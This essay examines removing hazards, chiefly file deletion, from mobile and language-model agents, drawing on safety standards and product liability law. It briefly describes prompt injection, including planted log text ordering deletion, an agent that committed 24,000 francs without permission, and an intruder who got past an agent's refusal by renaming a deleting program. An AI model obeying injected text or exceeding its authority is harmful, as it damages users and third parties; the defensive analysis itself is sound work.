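# Designing out hazards in autonomous software agents

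## Designing out a hazard, and what a mobile agent is

Designing out a hazard means changing a product to remove the hazard. Safety engineers try this before adding a guard or a warning. In the Stanford undergraduate thesis *The Law and Policy of Autonomous Software Agents*, Jacob Wobbrock (1998) applied this rule to programs that act for a user without step-by-step instruction. Wobbrock's example was a mobile agent, a program that travels across a network to work on other people's computers. If such an agent can delete files on the computers it visits, the engineer should first try to remove that ability.

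Removing a hazard often limits a product, and Wobbrock put removal first only where the product stays useful without the dangerous part. Otherwise, the engineer adds a guard, which leaves the danger in the product but keeps it within limits. The mobile agent might be allowed to delete a file only after sending a copy to its home computer. It might read each file before deleting it and save anything valuable, or have an undo command like the one in a word processor. Where neither is feasible, the engineer adds a warning. Wobbrock pointed to the warning messages in the Netscape web browser and suggested that a mobile agent could send similar messages home for its user to acknowledge.

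As Wobbrock saw, such messages make the agent wait for an answer. The user has to be at the keyboard to give permission, but people send out agents so that they can attend to something else. The copy-first guard needs less of the user's attention but has other drawbacks. Every copy has to cross the network and takes up space at the other end. If the file belongs to a client, the agent may also have put a confidential document on somebody else's computer. And the guard works only if the copy is complete before the deletion begins, which depends on the quality of code that an agent unable to delete would not need.

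### Hazard, risk, capability and authority

Safety standards distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", though everyday English uses the words almost interchangeably. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". OPSS, the British product safety regulator, uses the same definition and intends it to cover processes and premises as well as products and substances, so it extends easily to a program's ability to delete files. Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity (entry *risk*, 2013).

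Copying a file before deleting it makes a mistaken deletion less severe. A warning makes a mistaken deletion less likely if the user reads it and understands what the agent is about to do. Both measures lower the risk but leave the hazard in place. Removing the hazard eliminates the risk it poses, including the risk of accidents that nobody had thought of.

A host is a computer on which an agent runs or acts, and a remote host is any host other than the computer from which the user sent the agent. In the ordinary sense, which fits Wobbrock's example, a capability is an action that an agent can carry out. In computer security, *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro's paper on access control, uses the word more narrowly, for a reference that identifies an object, such as a file, and carries permission to use it.

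Miller and Shapiro also distinguish permission from authority. Permission covers what a program may do to the things it can reach directly, while authority covers all the effects it can cause, including those it causes through other programs. In an online discussion among security specialists, Alan Karp (2026) gave the example of someone who has permission to call a service that updates a database in response, and who therefore has authority to update the database. Similarly, an agent with no delete command of its own still has authority to delete files if a cleanup program on the host will remove them at the agent's request.

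Most programs hold far more authority than they need. Miller and Shapiro give the example of a solitaire game, which needs to draw in its window, respond to the player and perhaps save a game. But on the common operating systems of the time, it ran with all of the player's authority and could have searched the player's email without breaking any system rule. The principle of least privilege holds that a program should have only the authority its task needs, so the game would have access only to its window and its saved file.

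### An agent that surveys servers

In *Liability for Autonomous Agent Design*, Heckman and Wobbrock (1999) described a case in which the hazard looks easy to remove. A consultant looks after network servers for clients. Before starting a job, the consultant sends out mobile agents, which locate the client's server, gather information about the system and return with a profile. The agents then use the profile to assemble a report. One of the agents damages a client's system. The client sues, and the consultant blames the agent's developers.

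Heckman and Wobbrock did not specify the kind of damage. Wobbrock's thesis had named two ways a mobile agent might accidentally harm a remote server, deleting files and crashing the system, so suppose this agent deleted files. To do its survey, the agent has to find the server, list what is there, read settings and logs, and report. None of these tasks requires deleting anything. A developer might still have included a delete function, perhaps so the agent could remove its own temporary files, or because the same code was also used for maintenance. Without the function, the agent might leave temporary files behind and the consultant might need a separate program for maintenance, but the report would be the same.

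Some other agents need the hazardous ability to do their job. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996), which describes technology that General Magic was selling, illustrates the appeal of mobile agents with one that visits a file server and deletes every file at least two months old. That agent would have no purpose if it could not delete files, so its designer would have to use a guard instead, such as moving old files into a holding area for a month. Whether an engineer can design out a hazard therefore depends on the task as much as on the technology, and two agents with nearly the same code can need different solutions.

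### Why distance makes deletion more dangerous

A person who deletes the wrong file on a desktop computer usually notices and can often recover it. When an agent deletes files on a remote host, the user cannot see what it is doing and, as Heckman and Wobbrock warned, may have no way to call it back. They recommended that designers build in a recall command and a timer that destroys the agent after a set period or after it loses contact with its user. Both would stop an agent from doing more damage, but neither could restore a file if the agent had already deleted the only copy.

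Access rights increase the danger, because a mobile agent often needs all of its user's rights to be as effective as the user. To get them, it was usually given the user's identification certificate. The consultant in the survey case may well have an administrator's account on the client's server. An agent with that account can delete almost anything there, though its task is only to look. Asking the user to approve each visit would restore some control, but Heckman and Wobbrock thought this impractical for agents that move quickly among many servers.

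The files also belong to the client, who did not choose the agent, may not know it has arrived, and bears the loss. The consultant may not know which files mattered or whether a backup exists.

Wobbrock observed that developers cannot test a mobile agent completely, because it may encounter any environment that people can connect to a network. For example, an agent written for Windows servers might crash on a Unix server. Wobbrock proposed rehearsals on virtual machines, simulated computers in which an agent can do no outside damage, but a rehearsal covers only the environments that someone thought to simulate. An agent that has no way to delete files will not delete them even on a host that nobody foresaw. This is probably the best reason to prefer removing a hazard when an agent works on remote hosts. In 1999 the argument rested on invented cases, because Heckman and Wobbrock had no record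 of agent accidents to draw on.

### Travelling code and calls over a network

Although distance adds danger, White wanted programs to travel mainly because this would reduce network traffic. In remote procedure calling, the ordinary method, one computer sends another a request to perform a procedure and waits for the reply. To delete old files this way, the user's computer requests and receives a list of files, then sends a request and receives an acknowledgment for each file to be deleted. Deleting *n* files takes 2(*n* + 1) messages, or 1,002 messages for 500 files. A mobile agent needs only the message that carries it to the server, because it makes all its requests there.

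The saving mattered when home computers shared a telephone line with the household. A user could connect, send the agent off, disconnect, and connect again later to receive it. Guards and warnings would have worked poorly under these conditions. A guard that copied each file before the agent deleted it would have had to send every copy back over the slow line, and a user who was offline could not have answered a warning.

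Moving a program to the files it needs is only one way to bring the two together. In *Is Code Still Moving Around?*, Carzaniga, Picco and Vigna (2007) compared four designs by what moves and where the work happens.

| Design | Where the instructions start | Where the files are | Where the work takes place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client–server | Remote host | Remote host | Remote host, in answer to requests |
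| Remote evaluation | Home computer | Remote host | Remote host, which runs the instructions it receives |
| Code on demand | Remote host | Home computer | Home computer, once it has fetched the instructions |
| Mobile agent | Home computer | Remote host | Remote host, once the running program has moved there |

In remote evaluation, only the instructions cross the network, and a program already on the remote host carries them out. A mobile agent is a running program that moves between hosts, taking its intermediate results with it and continuing where it left off.

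Carzaniga and colleagues agreed with earlier researchers that other designs can do everything mobile agents can, though mobile agents sometimes do it faster or more flexibly. That helps to explain why mobile agents never spread. A census in 2000 counted 72 systems for building them, yet by 2007 no widespread application used them. An agent that collects data grows larger at every stop, which could cancel the promised savings in network traffic. Security was hard to provide. Sending code alone was usually a simpler way to customize a server than moving a running program. The failure of mobile agents to spread did little to reduce the hazard of remote deletion, because a delete request sent over the network destroys a file as thoroughly as an agent on the same machine would.

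### Language-model agents

Most agents in use today are language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that reads a file or sends an email. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), which compares these systems with older kinds of agent, the model reads a plain-language description of each tool, infers when it needs one and constructs the call at run time. For many of these agents, the list of tools is practically the whole environment.

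Most of these agents do not move between hosts. The model runs on its provider's computers or the user's and acts on other machines through commands and network interfaces, so it belongs in the client–server row of the table. Sometimes the agent writes a short script and has the remote host run it, which is remote evaluation because only the script moves. The term "mobile agent" has also acquired another meaning. The survey of "mobile agents" in *MobileRAG* (2025) includes a large class of programs that operate graphical interfaces and need not move their code between hosts.

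If the consultant's survey agent were rebuilt today, it might have separate tools for listing directories, reading files and sending the report. Each call would require a round trip over the network and a new decision by the model. *Beyond State Machines* (2026), which tested language-model agents on procedures for running mobile phone networks, found that this step-by-step method was slower and more prone to errors than giving the agent a single tool that held the whole procedure. All the models tested became less reliable as procedures grew longer. Like White's method, the single tool replaces a long exchange with one request. It would also suit hazard removal, because a developer could write a survey tool with no deletion step, and the model would have fewer choices to get wrong. If the survey never varies, the consultant may not need an agent. Guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate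 wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies tells organizations with repetitive tasks to consider other solutions, some of which may carry less risk.

Language models add the danger of prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text in the material it reads for an instruction. A log file on the client's server, for example, could contain a sentence telling the agent to delete a directory. The text can also be in web pages, documents, emails or images. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that developers may never fully fix the problem, according to Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025). Such text can come from established companies as well as criminals. Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese hosting company, had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating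 instructions, as The Hacker News reported in *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company described the prompts as a measure against abuse and said it would stop. In 1999, Heckman and Wobbrock relayed a similar worry, that a server might spy on a visiting agent or alter the data it carried.

Much of the 1998 analysis still applies despite the change in technology. The files still belong to someone else, the user is often absent, and an agent that uses its user's account can do whatever the account allows. White had already noted that when a procedure tries to delete files, the file server must identify whom it is acting for, whether or not the procedure has moved to the server. An agent that has never left is easier to recall. The consultant can shut down a program on a computer within reach, though a command that the server has already received may still run.

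The larger difference is that a conventional mobile agent follows steps its developer wrote in advance, while a language-model agent puts its steps together as it works. The developer of a conventional agent could look through the code for a delete instruction and remove it, but a language-model agent's code may not contain one. Telling the model never to delete anything doesn't remove its ability to do so. To design deletion out of the survey agent, the developer has to withhold every tool that can delete, including any general tool that runs whatever command the model writes.

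## The case for removal in safety engineering and product liability law

Engineers in many industries use the order that Wobbrock gave, with removal first, guards next and warnings last. ISO 12100, an international standard, sets this order for machinery. Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012), a national standard that reproduces the 2010 text of ISO 12100, calls it the "three-step method". The designer starts with "inherently safe design measures", which eliminate hazards or lower their risk through the design of the machine. Where that is impracticable or leaves too much risk, the designer adds safeguards such as fences and cut-out switches. Information for the user comes last and may not replace either of the earlier steps.

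The first step in ISO 12100 is broader than designing out a hazard, because it includes slowing a dangerous part as well as removing it. It is, however, the only step that can eliminate a hazard. The standard applies to software agents only by analogy. It defines harm as physical injury or damage to health and excludes damage to property, so a deleted file would not count as harm.

The American military standard MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (Department of Defense, 2012), is a closer fit because it covers software and treats monetary loss as a kind of harm. It divides the order into five steps, from most to least effective. The right-hand column below applies them to the consultant's survey agent.

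| Step in MIL-STD-882E | What it could mean for the survey agent |
|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard by choosing another design | The agent has no way to delete a file |
| Change the design to reduce the risk | The agent can delete only temporary files that it created |
| Add an engineered feature or device | The agent copies each file home before deleting it |
| Add a warning device | The agent alerts the consultant before it deletes anything |
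| Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | A manual tells the consultant to back up the server first |

The standard also grades how likely an accident is, from "Frequent" down to "Improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. A separate grade, "Eliminated", is only for hazards that are no longer present, so warnings and training cannot qualify a hazard for it. An accident that could cost $10 million or more still counts as a medium risk when it is improbable, and stops counting as a risk only when the hazard is gone.

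Neither text is quite the latest. GlobalSpec, a catalog of technical standards, lists a 2023 amendment to the military standard. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of ISO 12100, still covers safe design, safeguards and information for users.

### Inherently safer plants

Trevor Kletz, a safety specialist at the British chemical company ICI, turned the preference for removal into a method for designing chemical plants. He was responding to a 1974 explosion at Flixborough in England. A temporary pipe connection between two reactors failed and released 40 tons of hot cyclohexane vapor, which exploded and killed 28 people, according to NSPE's *How to Make Process Plants Inherently Safer*. Until then, the industry had mostly tried to control such hazards with better procedures, more safety devices and faster emergency response.

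Kletz asked why the plant had held so much cyclohexane. He explained in *Inherently Safer Plants* that it needed so much because the process was inefficient. Each pass through the reactors converted only a little of the raw material, so the plant had to keep recirculating the rest. A more efficient process would need less liquid, so a leak would release less. Kletz summed up the idea in the title of a 1977 lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak".

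Ten years after Flixborough, methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical, leaked from a plant at Bhopal in India. It was an intermediate, made in one stage of production and used up in another, and Kletz observed that storing such materials is convenient but not essential. Many companies cut their stocks drastically after the accident. A delete function in the survey agent would also be convenient but not essential.

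Removing a hazard sometimes reduces performance. Helium can be purified by passing it over very cold carbon, which absorbs the impurities. If the helium contains more oxygen than nitrogen, the carbon takes up the oxygen and the mixture can explode. Silica gel is less efficient, but it cannot burn, so the explosion cannot happen. In other cases removal saves money, because a plant that holds less material can use smaller equipment.

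Companies may be reluctant to adopt even a cheaper design. Kletz described a compact rotating machine called Higee that could halve the cost of distillation equipment and hold far less liquid. Few companies bought it, because managers doubted that rotating equipment would be reliable and the saving was too small a part of a whole project's cost to justify the risk of delay. A developer who leaves out a delete function doesn't face this obstacle, since the omission requires no new technology.

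Kletz criticized designers for giving no conscious thought to the size of their stocks of dangerous materials, but did not want to ban those materials. In a 1978 passage reprinted in CEP (2012), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, Kletz accepted that alternatives might often prove impossible and that good design and operation could then keep large stocks under control. In some products the hazard cannot be removed because the dangerous property is also the useful one. Gasoline has to burn, and White's agent for clearing out old files has to delete. The agent's designer, like an engineer building a refinery, can reduce the quantities and improve the controls but cannot make the product harmless.

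### Guards come off and warnings go unread

ISO 12100 puts safe design first because features built into a machine are likely to go on working, while even a good guard can fail or be bypassed, and users may ignore instructions. Kletz made the same point about fire insulation, which a vessel does not need if its contents cannot burn. Insulation works without anyone having to switch it on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and not put it back.

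Surveys in Germany suggest that workers often bypass guards. In 2006 the country's statutory accident insurers published the views of around 1,000 experts, who estimated that people had tampered with the protective devices on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, either permanently or from time to time. DGUV, the insurers' federation, reported that the usual motive was to make work easier or faster. DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* describes a later survey of close to 850 safety professionals, conducted from 2020 to 2022. It reports that supervisors tolerated the practice more than the researchers had expected, and that companies where they did so had more bypassed guards and more accidents as a result. *Defeating of safeguards*, an article by the consultancy IBF Solutions, puts the recent share of machines at about 27% and credits the insurers' surveys. All these figures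 are estimates by people in the trade rather than counts of machines, but even the lowest is far too high for a designer to assume that a guard will stay in place.

A guard that interferes with legitimate work gives users a reason to remove it. In the 1980s, many chain saws had a guard over the tip of the bar, because a saw whose tip strikes something hard can kick back into the user's face or neck. Users could not make certain cuts with the guard on, so they took it off for those cuts and then, as In Compliance Magazine's *Navigating the “Safety Hierarchy”* recounts, did not bother to put it back for the others. An agent that asks permission before every deletion similarly gives its user a reason to turn off the permission requests.

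Warnings have a mixed record. Disposable cigarette lighters carried the words "keep out of the reach of children", but adults left them within reach and several children died, so manufacturers made the lighters harder to light. A warning label seems to have done better on the green transformer boxes in American yards and parking lots. Small children had crawled into boxes left unlocked, and the makers could not remove the high voltage because transformers need it to work. Instead, they made the boxes harder to open and added a label designed to frighten children. A lawyer writing about the labels in a magazine knew of no child hurt by a labeled box since the early 1980s, but because the makers changed the boxes and the labels together, it is hard to tell which change worked.

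Wobbrock's copy-first guard can also fail without tampering if the network connection drops at the wrong moment. Removing the delete function rules out this failure, though the developer has to make sure nobody adds it back in a later version.

Ralph Barnett, an early proponent of the ranking, nevertheless warned in 1985 that it "was born out of consensus, not research" and that counterexamples were easy to find. A car or an aircraft has hundreds of hazards that nobody can remove or guard against, and if each had a warning, people would ignore them all. The magazine adds that the ranking puts removal first but gives no measure of how much cost or lost usefulness is too much, a complaint that matters more for agents.

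### When removal moves the danger

Removing one hazard can create another. Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, described how early refrigerators used ammonia, which is toxic and flammable, or sulfur dioxide, which is toxic and corrosive. In the 1930s manufacturers replaced them with chlorofluorocarbons, which removed those dangers from the home but later turned out to damage the environment. Engineers have since gone back to a flammable refrigerant, isobutane, in home refrigerators that need as little as 120 grams of it. Hendershot argued that a design can be inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard. Water-based paint, one of Hendershot's examples, avoids the fire hazard of solvent-based paint, but microorganisms can grow in it and may harm its users.

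The danger may also move elsewhere. A plant that stocks less of a chemical may need more frequent deliveries, as *Achieving Inherently Safer Designs* points out, and each delivery risks an accident on the road or during unloading. ISO 12100 therefore has the designer check, after each protective measure, whether it has introduced new hazards or increased other risks.

A part that an engineer removes may itself have been preventing harm. Early car air bags sometimes killed or seriously injured small people in collisions that would otherwise have hurt them little. One response was to let owners disarm the bags, which eliminated that hazard but left occupants worse off in a serious crash. Manufacturers later fitted bags that inflated with less force. These kept most of the protection and did less harm.

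Deletion can also prevent harm. A survey agent that cannot clean up after itself may leave a temporary file full of system settings on the client's server, where an intruder could find it. An agent that finds malicious software but cannot delete it has to leave it in place until a person arrives. If people still need files deleted, another person or program will do it. A tired administrator may type the wrong directory name, or a hurried consultant may give the work to a maintenance program with broader permissions than the agent had. The designer of the survey agent would probably do best to follow the example of the later air bags and let the agent delete only its own temporary files, provided the restriction works.

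### A worked comparison

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose that a consultant's agents make 10,000 visits to clients' servers and that on 1 visit in 5,000 an agent deletes a file it should have kept. Each mistake costs the client $20,000. The expected number of mistakes is two, so the expected loss is $40,000.

If a free guard stops 95% of the mistaken deletions, the expected loss falls to $2,000. Removing the delete function reduces that loss to zero, but a person then has to carry out each deletion the clients want, at $50 each. Removal is cheaper than the guard if clients want fewer than 40 deletions in the 10,000 visits, because 40 manual deletions cost $2,000.

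More generally, removal is cheaper when

*n* × *c* < *V* × *p* × *L* × (1 − *g*)

where *c* is the cost of a deletion by hand, *V* the number of visits, *p* the chance of a mistaken deletion on each visit, *L* the loss from each mistake, and *g* the share of mistakes that the guard stops. The result is very sensitive to *g*, as the table shows.

| Share of mistakes the guard stops | Expected loss with the guard | Removal is cheaper below |
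|---|---|---|
| 99% | $400 | 8 wanted deletions |
| 95% | $2,000 | 40 |
| 80% | $8,000 | 160 |
| No guard | $40,000 | 800 |

A guard that works 95% of the time when it is on may do much worse over a year if users sometimes switch it off. If it is off for a quarter of the visits, the expected loss rises from $2,000 to $11,500, and removal becomes the cheaper choice for fewer than 230 wanted deletions. Human error weakens the case for removal. If one in every 1,000 deletions by hand also destroys a file worth $20,000, the expected cost of each deletion by hand rises by $20 to $70. Compared with a guard that is always on, removal is then cheaper only up to 28 deletions.

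The survey agent clearly doesn't need the ability to delete, because its clients want no deletions, while White's agent clearly does, because one visit might call for hundreds. The calculation helps with agents that delete occasionally as part of some other job.

It has two weaknesses. The first is that a designer will rarely know the chance of a mistake. The Department of Defense standard calls it "difficult at best" to determine how likely a single software function is to fail, and says that past data can be used to estimate this for hardware but not for software. It therefore grades software by how severe an accident would be and how much control the software has. This uncertainty matters less for removal than for a guard. An agent that cannot delete causes no deletions whatever the rate of mistakes, but if the true rate is 1 in 500 rather than 1 in 5,000, the expected loss with the guard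 rises tenfold, to $20,000.

An average also doesn't show how losses are distributed. With the 95% guard, about nine in ten batches of 10,000 visits would have no mistaken deletion, but in the tenth some client would lose $20,000 or more. Because the consultant pays for the manual work and the client bears the loss of a file, a consultant who counted only their own costs would keep the delete function even if clients wanted only one deletion. Liability law can correct this by making the people who chose the design pay for some of the harm.

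### The risk-utility test

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law and varies by state. To win a negligence claim, an injured person must show that the designer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. In design cases, the two claims often depend on similar questions.

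Heckman and Wobbrock described a common negligence formula in which a court weighs the probability and severity of an injury against the burden of preventing it, which is close to the comparison above. If the clients wanted 30 deletions, doing them by hand would cost $1,500 and prevent an expected loss of $2,000, which would count against a designer who had kept the function. If they wanted 500, the cost would be $25,000, and the designer could reasonably keep the function with its guard. A designer could not use cost to justify leaving out a free guard.

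Courts commonly judge a design by the risk-utility test, also called the risk-benefit test. As Wobbrock explained it, a product is defective if making it safer would have cost less than the risk of leaving it as it was. John Wade, a law school dean, proposed seven factors for weighing the two sides, which Wobbrock drew from the 1974 case *Roach v. Kononen*:

1. how useful and desirable the product is;
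2. how likely it is to cause injury, and how serious the injury would probably be;
3. whether a safer substitute would meet the same need;
4. whether the maker could eliminate the danger without impairing the product's usefulness or making it too expensive;
5. whether the user could avoid the danger;
6. whether the user would be aware of the danger;
7. whether the maker could spread the loss through prices or insurance.

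The fourth factor is almost the same as Wobbrock's condition for designing out a hazard. Heckman and Wobbrock went further and wrote that in most states, as of 1999, a design was defective if the maker could have eliminated the risk without seriously reducing the agent's usefulness. Under that test, a developer who put a delete function in a survey agent would be in a weak position, because the report would have been the same without it. The fifth and sixth factors would not help the developer much either, because they concern the user, and the person who loses the files here is a client who may not know that an agent is on the server.

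The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* is an influential summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1998. Under it, a claimant in a design case normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Some courts had already moved toward this rule. In *Kallio v. Ford Motor Co.* (1986), a claimant suing under strict liability had to present evidence of a feasible safer design. The alternative design need not remove the hazard completely. For White's agent, it could be the holding area for old files, because an agent that could not delete at all would be a different product.

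A maker may argue that nobody knew how to build a safer version at the time. This "state of the art" defense could help the designer of a complicated guard, such as one that reads a file and judges whether it is valuable. It would be little help to a designer who could have left the function out, since programmers have always known how to omit a function.

American law also ranks design above warnings. Under the Third Restatement, a manufacturer that can reasonably design out a risk must generally do so instead of relying on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. In *Uloth v. City Tank Corp.* (1978), a Massachusetts court similarly held that a designer who could prevent a serious injury with a slight design change may not escape liability by warning of the danger.

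A warning can still reduce what a maker pays. Heckman and Wobbrock imagined a user who ignores a booklet's advice, installs an agent on an unsuitable computer and loses the contents of a hard drive. If a court found the user 90% at fault, the user could recover 10% of the loss in some states and nothing in others. That reasoning applies to someone who had the booklet, but the consultant's client never saw one.

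In some states, the test is whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, rather than whether its risk outweighs its usefulness. Wobbrock thought this test a poor fit for agents, because most people have no particular expectations of such complicated products. But many people have now used a language-model agent and may well expect it not to delete files they never mentioned.

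### Products that cannot be made safe

Some products are useful and necessary but remain dangerous however carefully they are made. The Second Restatement, published in 1965, calls them unavoidably unsafe and does not treat them as defective if the seller prepares them properly and gives adequate warnings. Its best-known example is the rabies vaccine, which could have serious side effects but protected people from a fatal disease. Wobbrock added dynamite and gasoline tankers, whose danger cannot be removed without destroying the product.

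Much of the danger from an agent built to delete old files is avoidable if a holding area would let the client recover a file for a month at little cost. Deletion is the agent's purpose, but it does not have to be irreversible. The argument for placing an agent in the category would be stronger if it erased confidential records, because a recoverable copy would defeat the purpose. Courts have used the category mainly for drugs and medical devices, so a software developer would be unwise to count on it.

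### Software and purely economic loss

These tests apply under strict liability only if the agent is a product. When Heckman and Wobbrock surveyed the law in 1999, strict liability covered tangible products but not services or information. They thought an agent sold to a mass market would probably qualify as a product, while one written for a single customer, or used to deliver a service, might not. A 1991 decision had suggested that courts might treat software differently from the contents of a book, but no court had yet acted on the suggestion.

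Abungu (2026) observes in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that courts and policymakers have since become more willing to treat AI systems as products. Abungu cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a chatbot case in which a federal court in Florida let product liability claims go forward in May 2025. That ruling came early in the case, and other courts do not have to follow it.

A harder obstacle for the consultant's client is that most states did not allow recovery under strict liability for purely economic loss, meaning financial loss without personal injury or property damage. A mistaken deletion may cost the client $20,000 in lost work without damaging the server. Whether the missing files count as damaged property is debatable. The client would probably first make a claim under its contract with the consultant, which may limit what the consultant has to pay. Strict liability, the part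 of American law that most clearly favors removal, may therefore not cover the most typical harm from a deleted file.

### European law

European law makes the ranking of safety measures binding for some products. The Machinery Directive and the Machinery Regulation that replaces it in January 2027 both require manufacturers to apply the measures in a fixed order. IBF Solutions explains that a manufacturer therefore may not use the operating instructions to deal with a hazard if an economically feasible design change would eliminate it.

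The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 9(5), providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible". For risks they cannot eliminate, they must add control measures where appropriate. They must also inform the organizations that use the system and, where appropriate, train them. Like ISO 12100, the article puts elimination and reduction in the same step, so a provider could satisfy it by narrowing a delete function instead of removing it. That step mentions technical feasibility but not cost, which makes it look stricter than the American test, although providers only have to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

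The article would not apply to most agents that survey servers. The high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, education, credit scoring and the safety of critical infrastructure, and the relevant risks are those to health, safety and fundamental rights. An agent that served as a safety component in a power grid could be covered, but one that profiles a small firm's web server almost certainly would not be. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to the listed uses from August 2, 2026, and to AI in products already under EU safety law a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for the regulated products.

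Directive 2024/2853, the EU's new law on liability for defective products, treats software as a product however the supplier delivers it, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A claimant does not have to prove that the maker was careless. The directive also counts the destruction or corruption of data as damage, and its preamble gives the example of files deleted from a hard drive. Compensation can include the cost of recovering the files, but if the owner can restore them from a backup at no cost, there may be no loss to compensate.

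Those provisions would not help the consultant's client in the survey case, because the directive protects only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes. The client is a business, or at least uses the server for business, so it would have to rely on its contract or on other national law. A private person whose family photographs an agent had deleted would have a much stronger claim under the directive.

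EU member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law. The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after that date, while the 1985 directive continues to cover older products. Because a directive works through national legislation, a private claimant in a country that misses the deadline generally cannot rely on the new rules against a company until that country adopts them.

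### Recent work on liability for agents

Developers of language-model agents can make an argument that chain saw makers could not, which is that the agent chose its own steps and nobody could have predicted them. A California law, AB 316, limits this argument by preventing anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from offering the system's autonomy alone as a defense.

Abungu addresses the same argument in negligence law, where a defendant is liable only for foreseeable harm. Abungu argues that agents are opaque and unpredictable largely because developers chose accuracy and efficiency over designs that people could understand, and that developers should not escape liability as a result. Courts should therefore ask whether a broad category of harm was foreseeable, and leave the exact chain of events to later stages of the case. Abungu confines the proposal to personal injury, but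 the reasoning extends easily to deletion. Anyone who gives an agent a delete tool can foresee that it may delete the wrong thing, even if they cannot foresee why it will delete a particular directory.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a standard of care for developers. The agent would have to describe its plan and get the user's confirmation before any action that is irreversible, affects third parties or has serious financial or legal consequences. The developer would also have to keep logs that would let a court reconstruct where the agent departed from its assignment. A user who knowingly switched the agent to an autonomous mode might share the blame, but a general permission to act alone would not cover every serious act. In the terms of the engineering standards, confirmation is a guard, and it has the weaknesses of other guards because the user may be absent or may approve without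 reading.

One of Yao's cases suggests why a lawyer might settle for a guard rather than removal. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that a man had asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay. The organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao would ask whether the developer had provided spending caps, limited authority or a confirmation step.

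Removal would have been difficult here because the agent needed only the ability to send a message to make the promise. Withholding every payment tool would not have prevented it, and withholding messaging would also have prevented the agent from arranging a meeting.

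## What must be absent for a capability to be gone

In the Davos case, the agent could still have committed its user's money without the payment tools. An engineer removing a hazard therefore has to consider every sequence of actions the agent can still take. The hazard is gone when none of them leads from an allowed starting state to the harmful state.

A state here means the condition of the host at one moment, including which files exist, what they contain and how much room the disk has. Let *S* be the set of states in which the agent may start work, *A* the set of actions left to it, and *H* the set of harmful states. If *R*(*S*, *A*) is the set of all states the agent can reach from *S* by any number of actions in *A*, the engineer has designed out the hazard when

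*R*(*S*, *A*) ∩ *H* = ∅

or in words, when no reachable state is harmful. A guard usually leaves a harmful state within reach, as Wobbrock's copy-first guard does when the network fails partway through a copy.

The actions in *A* include requests to other programs, so the definition concerns authority rather than permission. Whether a capability is gone also depends on the choice of *S*. A survey agent may be harmless on most servers but dangerous on one whose cleanup program deletes any file a visitor names. A developer who claims to have removed an agent's ability to delete files should therefore say which hosts the claim covers.

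### Deleting, overwriting and filling the disk

Suppose that a client's server holds one important file and that the developer takes away the agent's powers one at a time.

| Actions left to the agent | Worst state it can reach |
|---|---|
| Read, create, overwrite, delete | The file is gone |
| Read, create, overwrite | The file is there, but its content is gone |
| Read, create | The file is intact, but the disk is full |
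| Read, create up to a fixed amount of space | The file is intact and the disk has room |

For the client, the second row is as bad as the first. In the third, a full disk does no harm to existing files but stops other programs from saving new ones, so the client could lose a day's orders. In *On the Security of UNIX*, Ritchie (1977) warned that Unix put no limit on the disk space a user could take, and that a malfunctioning program could easily use it all by accident. Administrators can now set such limits. The developer can stop at the third row if *H* contains only the loss of existing files, but the agent also needs a limit on disk space if *H* contains any loss of the client's data.

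The first step is more complicated on Unix and related systems such as Linux, where a directory is a list of names that lead to files. The POSIX Programmer's Manual's *unlink(3p)* describes deletion as removing a directory entry, so a program needs permission to write to the directory to delete a file. Making the file read-only protects it from overwriting but not from deletion.

Permission to write to a directory covers both creating and deleting files there, as Ritchie explained. An agent that has to leave its report in a client's shared directory can normally delete the other files in it. The Linux manual's *unlink(2)* (2026) lists several exceptions. If the directory has a setting called the sticky bit, an ordinary program can delete a file only if the program's account owns the file or the directory. Linux also prevents the deletion of files marked immutable or append-only, and of anything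 on a read-only file system. For the survey agent, the simplest solution is probably a separate directory that holds only its reports.

According to the same manual, removing a file's name destroys the content only if no other name leads to the file and no running program has it open. Giving an important file a second name in another directory therefore easily protects it from deletion, but not from overwriting, because both names lead to the same content.

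Ordinary permissions do not restrain the Unix administrator's account, the super-user, which Ritchie called "a theoretical, and usually practical, blemish on any protection scheme". Giving the consultant's agent a separate read-only account would avoid the problem. The profile might then lack some settings that only an administrator can see, unless the client let the new account read those files.

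### A renamed command

Heckman and Wobbrock adapted another case from a 1997 book on agents. A desktop agent does housekeeping on a Unix computer, such as removing old files and backing up documents, on text commands from its user. An intruder intercepts a command and changes it to one that would delete the user's files. The agent recognizes the danger and refuses. The intruder then installs a program that does the same thing, gives it a harmless name, and sends the agent that name instead. The agent runs the program, which deletes the files.

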